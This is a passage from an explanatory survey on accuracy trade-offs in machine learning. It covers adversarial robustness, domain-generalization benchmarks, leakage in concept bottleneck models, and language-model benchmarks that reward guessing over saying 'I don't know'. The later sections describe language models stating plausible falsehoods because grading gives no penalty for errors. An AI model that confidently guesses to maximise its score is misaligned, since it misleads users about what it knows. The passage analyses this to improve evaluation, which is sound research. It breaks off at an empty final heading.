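The proof by Tsipras and colleagues applies to their artificial task, where the two classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether classes of real pictures also overlap. They defined the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart, while the usual attack moves a picture by 0.031. Three other image datasets also had gaps of at least three times the attack size, after the researchers excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

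A gap this large makes it possible for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Given every possible picture in each class, a classifier could assign each input to the nearest class. If the classes are 0.212 apart and an attacker can move a picture by at most 0.031, the picture stays at least 0.181 from any other class, so the answer does not change. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if different classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier makes no errors even when an attacker can move each picture by up to *r*. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these image tasks.

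Their theorem shows that the classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. Constructing it requires the true extent of each class, and training provides only examples. A new picture of a dog may be equally far from the dogs and the cats in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on a finite set of pictures do not prove perfect accuracy on all possible ones. Ilyas and colleagues had described an artificial task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it.

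The experiments suggest that robust networks have difficulty learning from limited examples. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of its training pictures correctly but only 83.51% of the test pictures, while the ordinary network scored 100% and 93.81%. The researchers then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorized details. On photographs of house numbers, this raised one robust method's accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19%, close to the ordinary network's 96.66%. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reached only 85.20%.

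The gap remains in recent work. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 and listed on a public leaderboard. Its fairest comparison pairs a robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture.

| Benchmark and attack | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean gap to a matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
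| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the overall size of the change | 20 | 91.79% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points |

Only two robust models beat the ordinary models they were matched with, each by less than half a point. The gaps would be much larger against the best ordinary model on each benchmark (17.88 points on ImageNet, for example), but they would then partly reflect differences in architecture. About half of Bunzel's matches pair models whose architectures are only similar, and he took the ordinary models' scores from published results instead of retraining each robust model without its constraint. The figures are therefore only a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost to robust training.

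Newer methods keep more accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains for several attack sizes at once. On CIFAR-10, a small network reached 92.08% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 43.45% under attacks of size 8/255. Giving unaltered pictures more weight in training raised both figures, to 92.77% and 44.85%. In a larger network, the same change raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered accuracy under attack from 48.27% to 46.63%. The trade-off evidently isn't fixed, although *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as hard to handle.

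### Benchmarks that cannot penalize unreliable features

Besides attacking a model, a test can penalize unreliable features by using data from a new source, such as photographs from another country or X-rays from another hospital. Researchers call this domain generalization, and they have developed training methods meant to make a model ignore cues specific to one source. Models trained this way have often done no better than ordinarily trained ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed from seven datasets and found that ordinary training, carefully done, matched the best results of the specialized methods.

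Researchers also noticed that models with higher accuracy on familiar data were usually more accurate on new data too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If relying on shortcuts hurt accuracy on new data, some models should do better on familiar data but worse on new data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the benchmarks are flawed because their new data do not change the unreliable cues in a way that hurts the models using them.

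Suppose two models are trained to tell cows from camels, and 95% of the training pictures have the usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels). One model uses only the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time. The other uses both shape and background but relies on the background when they conflict, because it was more reliable in training. The second model's accuracy then equals the share of test pictures with the usual background, so which model scores higher depends on that share.

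| Test pictures with the usual background | Shape-only model | Rival that follows the background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 85% | 95% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 50% | 85% | 50% |
| 10% | 85% | 10% |

The test with 90% usual backgrounds involves a distribution shift but still rewards the rival. A researcher who used it would conclude that ignoring the background loses five points and brings no benefit. The shape-only model wins only when the background becomes less reliable than the shape. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper, gives the general condition that non-causal correlations must be reversed or sufficiently weakened in the new data. Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark well-specified if its shift can reveal a model's reliance on such correlations, and they show that accuracy on the line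 disappears when the conditions for a well-specified benchmark hold.

The audit found that most leading benchmarks of this kind still show accuracy on the line. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025), an account of the audit, illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays included a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube can score well at any hospital that treats patients before X-raying them, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

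An average score can also hide the cases in a benchmark that would reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets and found groups of related examples, sometimes making up more than half of a test set, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse, the reverse of the usual pattern.

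Accuracy on the line is a problem only for some purposes. On a farm whose cows always stand on grass, the rival is the better choice. But a test with grassy backgrounds can't show that the rival recognizes cows, or that a training method designed to ignore backgrounds has failed. When models restricted to causal features lose, the same question arises of whether the cue still holds in the test data. For evaluations where the cue should no longer hold, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for data from before and after a natural upheaval, such as a pandemic.

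## Concept bottleneck models and the information that leaks through them

An adversarially trained classifier can't rely on patterns invisible to people. A concept bottleneck model is constrained further, because its final answer may depend only on features people have named. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates whether the bird has black wings, a hooked beak and so on, and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. A user can read the estimates and correct a wrong one, and the model then updates its prediction.

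Concept bottleneck models are less accurate than ordinary neural networks on some benchmarks, and the strictest versions can also score lower than looser ones. Part of the looser versions' accuracy comes from information that the concept names do not express.

### The architecture and its variants

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed how to turn almost any neural network into a concept bottleneck model. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept. The part of the network up to that layer is the concept predictor *g*, which turns an input *x* into concept estimates. The part after it is the label predictor *f*, which turns those estimates into a label *y*, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Training requires pictures annotated with both concepts and labels, but the trained model needs only the picture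 to make a prediction.

Soft estimates give *f* a probability for each concept, such as 0.9 for black wings, while hard estimates give it only yes or no. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes two ways to get yes-or-no answers: round each probability at 0.5, or draw many random sets of answers according to the probabilities and average the resulting predictions.

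Developers can also train the two parts in different ways:

- In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept annotations and meets the output of *g* only at test time.
- In sequential training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from its estimates.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimizing (label loss) + *λ* · (concept loss). A small *λ* puts the label first, and at *λ* = 0 nothing ties the units to their concepts.

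Koh and colleagues tested independent models, as well as soft sequential and joint models, on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. They also built a version with misleading backgrounds by cutting out each bird and pasting it onto a new scene. Each species always appeared in one kind of place in training and in a different kind in the test.

| Model | Error on CUB | Error with misleading backgrounds |
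|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

When the backgrounds changed, the bottleneck models became more accurate than the ordinary network. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and is less closely tied to any of them than the species is. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect every set of concepts to give the same protection. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts such as bone spurs, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network even without any change in the data.

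### How soft concepts carry extra information

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so a hard model cannot distinguish them. A jointly trained soft model could learn to give cats, say, 0.97 for fur and 0.95 for tail, and dogs 0.95 for fur and 0.97 for tail. All four numbers are close to the correct value of 1, but *f* can predict the species from which concept has the larger number.

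Researchers call this concept leakage. It differs from the leakage in LeakBench, where agents used hospital records that would not yet exist at admission. In concept leakage, the leaked information comes from the photograph itself, so it will still be available when someone uses the model. But the leakage breaks the rule that the answer depends only on the named concepts.

Joint training encourages leakage, but Mahinpei et al. (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that sequential training causes it too. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and they had removed every four and five from the training and test images, so both concepts were always false. Odd and even digits were equally common, so a model that used only the concepts should have been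 right 50% of the time. They first trained *g* to predict the concepts, without odd or even labels, and then trained *f* on its output. The model was right 69% of the time.

The extra 19 points came from the way a network computes a probability. Its estimate that a digit is a four depends on how far the picture lies from the learned boundary between fours and other digits. A nine that resembles a four might get 0.02, and a zero 0.0001. Both round to "no", but the exact numbers show roughly where each picture lies among the others. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "four" output correlated at −0.72 with position along the direction in which the pictures varied most. That position alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

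This experiment is a shortcut-only baseline, because the concepts contribute nothing and any accuracy above 50% is leakage. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with random ones, each defined by an arbitrary plane that divides the space of possible images in two. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time with 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft values |
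|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft values always did better, and their advantage grew with the number of concepts. Hard values still reached 78%, even though no person could say what the concepts meant. Yes-or-no answers limit how much information each concept can carry, but a large set of them can still describe a picture in some detail.

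Leakage can also stand in for a concept that the developers left out. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, where the label was yes if at least two of them held. They then gave a model only two of the concepts. Those two agree half the time, and then they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on the missing concept and the model can only guess, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. A network trained on the two true concepts reached the corresponding AUC limit of 0.875, but a jointly trained soft model with the same two concepts scored 0.999. Each of its two concept units also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit that represented only its own concept would have scored 0.5.

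### Unreliable explanations and corrections

A model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease might rely heavily on its value for "increased tremors". Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if this value also carries other information about the patient, a doctor can't conclude from the model's reliance on it that tremors and the disease go together in the data. In their three-concept task, the leaky models' weights made one concept look more important than it was.

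Havasi and colleagues found an extreme case on the bird photographs, where a joint model with *λ* = 0.01 predicted the right species 82.1% of the time but got all 112 concepts right in only 0.1% of pictures. That standard is demanding, but a hard model met it in 68.0% of pictures.

Corrections can fail because they overwrite the leaked information. In the cat and dog example, the model gives a dog 0.95 for fur and 0.97 for tail. If a user confirms that the animal has fur and sets that value to 1, fur becomes the larger number, and the model changes its correct answer to "cat". Havasi and colleagues found this kind of problem in their sequential and joint soft models, which lost accuracy as they received more true concept values and still made mistakes when they had them all. Hard models and independently trained soft models improved with correction. The independent soft models avoided the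 problem because their label predictors were trained on true yes-or-no annotations and so could not learn a code hidden in the decimals.

Researchers can test for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on its own concept estimates with its accuracy when it receives the true concepts. If the label predictor *f* uses what the concepts mean, accuracy should be at least as high with the true concepts. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), true concepts raised the accuracy of a hard model but sharply lowered that of LF-CBM, a leaky model. The paper also retrains a model with shuffled concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if no information leaks.

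A more formal approach, taken for example in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), uses information theory. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. A concept leaks information about the label if

*I*(estimated concept; label) > *I*(true concept; label)

When the concept estimates are continuous, researchers can only approximate the left side. Replacing the estimates with the true concepts is easier and comes close to rerunning the test with the shortcut closed, because it removes any extra information the decimals carried. But it also corrects the model's ordinary errors about the concepts, so a model that leaks a little may still improve.

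### Recovering the accuracy without leakage

Havasi and colleagues traced the hard model's lower accuracy to two causes. The concepts may not contain enough information to determine the label, or the concept predictor may be too inflexible. A standard concept predictor estimates each concept separately, so if it can't tell whether an animal has fur or scales, it may give each a 50% chance. A hard model that draws its answers from these probabilities will give the animal both or neither half the time. A soft model can learn during training what such a pair of probabilities usually means.

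Their remedy for the second cause is an autoregressive predictor, which estimates the concepts one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account. Once it has predicted fur, for example, it can set the probability of scales close to zero. They tested it on the birds and on hospital records. For the hospital records, the model used concepts such as "severe fever" to predict a score from 0 to 15 that is used to alert staff to abnormal vital signs. In the table, "all concepts" is the share of cases in which the model got every concept right.

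| Model | Birds: species | Birds: all concepts | Hospital: score | Hospital: all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% | 45.9% | 38.7% |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% | 47.6% | 38.7% |
| Soft, joint (*λ* = 0.1) | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% | 38.7% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% | 48.5% | 41.0% |

On the bird data, the ordinary hard model trailed the best soft one by 3.2 points, and the autoregressive predictor closed 2.2 points of that gap. On the hospital records, the autoregressive predictor turned a 1.4-point deficit into a 0.5-point lead. The bird comparison is not perfectly even, because the hard models had a larger label predictor than the soft ones and trained for longer. This makes the 3.2-point gap uncertain, but it matters less for the 2.2-point gain, since both hard models had the larger label predictor.

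Both datasets have complete concept sets, meaning that the concepts contain all the information in the input about the label. To study the other cause, Havasi and colleagues trained models on only some of the concepts and added a side-channel of extra yes-or-no units with no assigned meaning, which the model could use for information missing from the named concepts. With the side-channel, the hard model matched the accuracy of the joint soft model, and correcting the named concepts still worked.

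A user who wants an answer based on the named concepts alone can average out the side-channel, and accuracy then returns to that of a hard model without one. The difference shows how much the concepts are missing. Havasi and colleagues turn this into a completeness score,

*C* = *I*(label; concepts) / *I*(label; concepts and input)

which equals 1 when the input adds nothing to the concepts. The side-channel's units may mean nothing to a person, so it makes the model no easier to understand, but it does keep the unexplained information in a known place. It is also slow to train. On the hospital records, one pass through the data took 309 seconds with both remedies and 27 seconds for the ordinary hard model.

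### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that trying to eliminate leakage makes these models impractical. Concept annotations are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task needs, so real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. If nobody has annotated scales, a model restricted to the remaining concepts will have trouble recognizing reptiles, however well it is trained. Automatic methods that take concepts from large AI models don't solve this, because the resulting bottleneck models still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. User studies suggest that people care more about accuracy than interpretability, so Espinosa Zarlenga expects them to reject a model that gives up much accuracy.

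The paper therefore proposes a standard for "benign leakage". First, the part of the model outside the named concepts should hold all the information about the label that is in the input but missing from the concepts. Second, the information about each named concept should sit in the part that a correction overwrites, so that a correction changes only that concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty equal to the model's average label loss when every named concept has its true value.

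The main experiment kept 22 of CUB's 112 concepts and compared two models. The leaky model was a hybrid with one unit for each of the 22 concepts and 500 unnamed units. The other was an independently trained soft model with only the concept units, which leaks very little.

| | Hybrid, with penalty | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept accuracy (AUC, as a percentage) | 93.7 | 93.9 |

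The hybrid named far more species than the independent model and was about as good at recognizing the concepts. Its accuracy also rose as it received true concepts, which did not happen when Espinosa Zarlenga trained the same hybrid without the penalty. To see whether the hybrid and the independent model used concepts in the same way, the paper compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared an average of 4.31 of the five. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while the hybrid without the penalty shared 2.01 with the independent model.

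These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they are weaker evidence that the hybrid is as interpretable as the model it was compared with. The hybrid's extra 25.7 points must come largely from the 500 unnamed units. Comparing only the five largest weights could miss the effect of those units, because many small weights can add up to a large effect. The other model was also a soft independent model, the least accurate kind on birds in the tests by Havasi and colleagues, so a better model without leakage might have narrowed the gap.

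In reply to the worry about explanations, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. This seems wrong for a hard model. It will misidentify more birds, but its concepts account for every prediction, including the mistakes. The hybrid's concepts account for only part of each prediction, and a user can't tell how large that part is.

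The paper concedes more on safety, accepting that leakage may badly damage corrections under a distribution shift and may help a model learn shortcuts, which could make it fail on new data or treat people unfairly. Espinosa Zarlenga calls these concerns legitimate and does not try to disprove them, arguing that shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is true, but many people would choose a bottleneck to keep such shortcuts out. If the pneumonia model had contained 500 unnamed units, one of them could have learned the asthma rule without producing a curve that doctors could find and delete.

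Four months later, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, qualified the defense in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They proved that a model can satisfy one condition exactly and the other almost exactly, and still get much worse when someone corrects it. They then trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the penalty, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, the model was at some point worse than it had been before any corrections.

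Few users would check all 50 concepts, so these intermediate stages are what matter in practice. A second penalty, on any single correction that increases the loss, reduced the share of harmful correction orders to 51.4% and left species accuracy at about 78%. The harm was usually small, but greater when the concepts explained less of the label.

### Why the hard model loses

The hard model can score lower both because the benchmark rewards a shortcut and because concepts are missing, and how much each contributes depends on the concept set. When the set is complete, missing concepts can't explain the gap, so the joint soft model's 3.2-point lead on the birds came at least partly from leakage, which made up for a weak concept predictor. The autoregressive model recovered most of those points while still passing only yes-or-no answers, so the constraint itself accounts for little of the gap.

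With 22 concepts, most of the 25.7-point gap probably reflects information the concepts leave out. No label predictor can recover a distinction that its inputs do not contain. For an app that only has to name birds, this loss of accuracy is a real drawback of the constraint, and using the leaked information is legitimate because users' photographs will contain it too.

The same information is a shortcut if the test is meant to find a model that a doctor can check and correct. An answer that bypasses the concepts still gets full credit under species accuracy. When Havasi and colleagues supplied the true concepts, the hard models became more accurate than the joint soft models that had previously beaten them. Some of the extra information also may not help in new surroundings. Koh and colleagues found that the joint model's four-point lead over the independent one disappeared when the backgrounds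 became misleading, although they had retrained both models on artificial pictures for that test.

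## Language models that decline to answer when unsure

A hard concept bottleneck model loses points because it withholds part of what it detects in a picture. A language model trained to say "I don't know" when it is unsure similarly withholds guesses, some of which would have been right. This lowers its score on most benchmarks, because they give a lucky guess the same credit as a known answer and don't deduct points for wrong answers. Testers can correct for this more easily than in the earlier cases, since they can often regrade the same answers under a different rule.

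### Why guessing always pays

The usual metric gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining earns 0, so answering scores better on average whenever *p* is above 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, and one that guesses blindly on a multiple-choice test with ten options scores about 10%.

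*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a wrong answer scores the same as declining, the best guess has a higher expected score than declining. The proof applies to any question with a right answer and a finite number of plausible answers. The probabilities that each answer is right add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance of being right. The proof also covers models that can search the web, because they still score better on average by guessing when the search finds nothing.

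The shortcut formula given at the start fits this case well. The skill *s* is the share of questions the model knows, *a* is the share of its guesses that are right, and *u* is how often it guesses when it doesn't know. Suppose two copies of a model know the answers to 60 of 100 questions with four options each. One copy declines the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on them, gets about 10 right and scores about 70. Both copies know the same answers, so the whole gap comes from the metric rewarding guesses.

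### How false answers arise and survive

Kalai and colleagues use this result to explain why language models still hallucinate, meaning they state plausible falsehoods. In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant.

Pretraining would lead to false statements even if the text contained none. To show why, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the task of sorting a mixture of true and false ones. Anyone can turn a language model into a sorter by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that rarely writes falsehoods would therefore also sort well, and if good sorting is impossible, so is reliable writing. When there are many more false statements than true ones, and the model's probabilities match the text well overall, the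 relationship is roughly

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell a true one from a false one unless the true one was in its training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in that text is a good estimate of the share that never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

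Post-training could remove most of these errors by teaching the model to decline. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them entirely by saying "I don't know" whenever those couldn't supply the answer. But developers want high benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this pushes them toward models that guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks that were prominent in mid-2025, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets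 5 or 6.

The survey is small, but it covers tests that developers cite when they release a model. The evidence that such tests cause hallucinations is weaker, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but says they set the wrong incentives.

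### Two models on SimpleQA

The summary compares two of OpenAI's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that graders mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and that an ideal model gets as many right and as few wrong as possible.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
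| Declined | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

If each error subtracts *k* points, the scores per 100 questions are 22 − 26*k* and 24 − 75*k*. They are equal when 49*k* = 2, so the order reverses once the penalty exceeds 2/49, or about 0.04 points per error. OpenAI rounded the percentages, so the true threshold could be between about 0.02 and 0.06.

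| Cost of an error | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 15.5 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The two models differ in more than how readily they guess, so this comparison can't show how much accuracy gpt-5-thinking-mini lost by declining. To measure that, OpenAI would have to make it answer every question. It would need to get only 2 of its 52 declined questions right to match o4-mini's accuracy, which seems likely. The lower rows of the table are somewhat unfair to both models, since nobody had told them that errors would be penalized so heavily.

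### Confidence targets and calibration

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*)

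Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*

Answering therefore scores higher on average than declining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The formula gives a penalty of 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2), and 9 for 90%. A target of zero gives the usual metric, with no penalty.

Conversely, a penalty of *k* corresponds to a confidence target of *k*/(1 + *k*). The break-even penalty of 2/49 on SimpleQA corresponds to a target of 2/51, or about 4%, so o4-mini is the better of the two models only for someone who would accept an answer with a 4% chance of being right.

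To follow such a rule, a model has to be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an overconfident model is 80% sure of a group of answers but gets only 60% of them right. With a target of 75%, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), when declining would have scored zero.

Calibration is different from knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline a question in that language, while a model with some knowledge has to assess whether that is enough to answer. Post-training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

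Humanity's Last Exam already collects a confidence score from models with each answer and reports the calibration error. But a model that gets every question wrong and reports 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. Kalai and colleagues propose testing "behavioral calibration" instead, by asking a model the same questions with different confidence targets and checking that it declines more often as the target rises. At a target of 90%, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right. They leave open whether existing models can do this.

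### Rankings when errors cost a point

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put a penalty into practice at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their benchmark had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. The instructions told models that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer, but did not state the penalty. The score is

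100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A wrong answer therefore loses one point, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are wrong, partly correct or declined. The wrong-answer figures in the table are calculated from the published accuracies, hallucination rates and scores.

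| Model (November 2025) | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | about −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus came first of 36 models, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly, a reversal like the one on SimpleQA. But a model that often guessed soon took first place despite the penalty. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% but won because it answered more questions correctly.

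The most accurate model lost first place twice more in later Artificial Analysis rankings, though only narrowly the second time. The dates of the two middle rows are approximate.

| Date | Most accurate model | Highest score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5 (39%) | Claude 4.1 Opus (4.8) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | GPT-6 Astra (44) |
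| Late 2026, revised questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) |

GPT-5.5 came third in the April ranking with a score of 20, so about 37% of its answers were wrong. In September, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by one point. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with no loss of accuracy. A newer model may know more, so Astra's accuracy might have risen if it had kept guessing as often. Still, the result shows that a developer can make a new model decline much more often without its accuracy falling below its predecessor's.

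The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision with 3,000 questions. Its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest score, 67, so it gets about 12% of questions wrong and declines or partly answers about 9%. Among the leading developers' models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Neither is in the top three, which are all versions of Fable 5.2 with scores of 64 or more, so neither can have an accuracy above about 66%.

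The models that decline most readily therefore do not currently score highest, even with a one-point penalty for errors, because Fable 5.2 gets enough answers right to make up for its wrong ones. A stricter penalty might change this. If one of the Gemini models got 60% right, its hallucination rate would imply about 1.6% wrong, and it would overtake Fable 5.2 once the penalty exceeded about 1.8 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 65%. It would then be the better model for a user who needs to be 90% sure of an answer.

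The Fable scores come from a combination of models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the questions in its place. The later Fable models also appear in the rankings with a fallback model.

### Hidden ignorance

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis's September ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knew few of the answers, had the lowest rate, 1%. The score that penalizes wrong answers is harder to exploit by declining, but Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth at launch, with a score of 0.

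No real model declined every question, and even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of them. The problem has also become smaller at the top of the ranking, where models now score far above 0. But on a benchmark that is hard for every model, one that answers nothing could still come first, as it would on SimpleQA in the table above if each wrong answer lost a point.

Reporting more than one score helps separate declined questions from wrong answers. Google's FACTS benchmark gives accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and scored 55.7% on the first measure and 64.3% on the second. Accuracy on attempted questions would mislead on its own, because a model could score 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest. A tester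 can also ask each question twice, once with the option to decline and once without it. The second run shows how many questions the model can answer correctly, and comparing it with the first shows how many of those correct answers are lost when the model is allowed to decline.

A model that declines to answer when unsure can withhold useful information. A historian looking for leads to check in an archive may want an answer that is only 30% likely to be right, so declining makes the model less useful to them. The extra points that a rival model earns from informed guesses also partly reflect knowledge.

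### Who chooses the penalty

Any penalty for errors involves a judgment about how bad they are compared with declining to answer. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked above GPT-5 on AA-Omniscience despite answering less than half as many questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point per error. GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Haiku about 5, putting GPT-5 ahead.

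The size of the penalty for wrong answers can also decide which version of a model ranks higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but also gave more wrong answers when it didn't know. By the published rates, it gained about 1.8 right answers and 1.8 wrong ones per 100 questions. The two models tied because a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a right answer adds. Fable 5.1 would rank higher with any smaller penalty, and Fable 5 with any larger one.

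Grading without a penalty also makes this judgment, because it treats a false answer as no worse than an honest "I don't know". Few people would accept that standard from a doctor or a lawyer. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm in each use, which is impractical for a general test, so they want the question to state the target. A model that can adjust to any stated target could come first at all of them, so the choice of target would matter less. Until tests work this way, publishing scores for a range of penalties would show which rankings depend on the choice of penalty. The SimpleQA reversal hardly depends on it, because it holds for every penalty above about 0.04.

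### Tuning a model to the penalty

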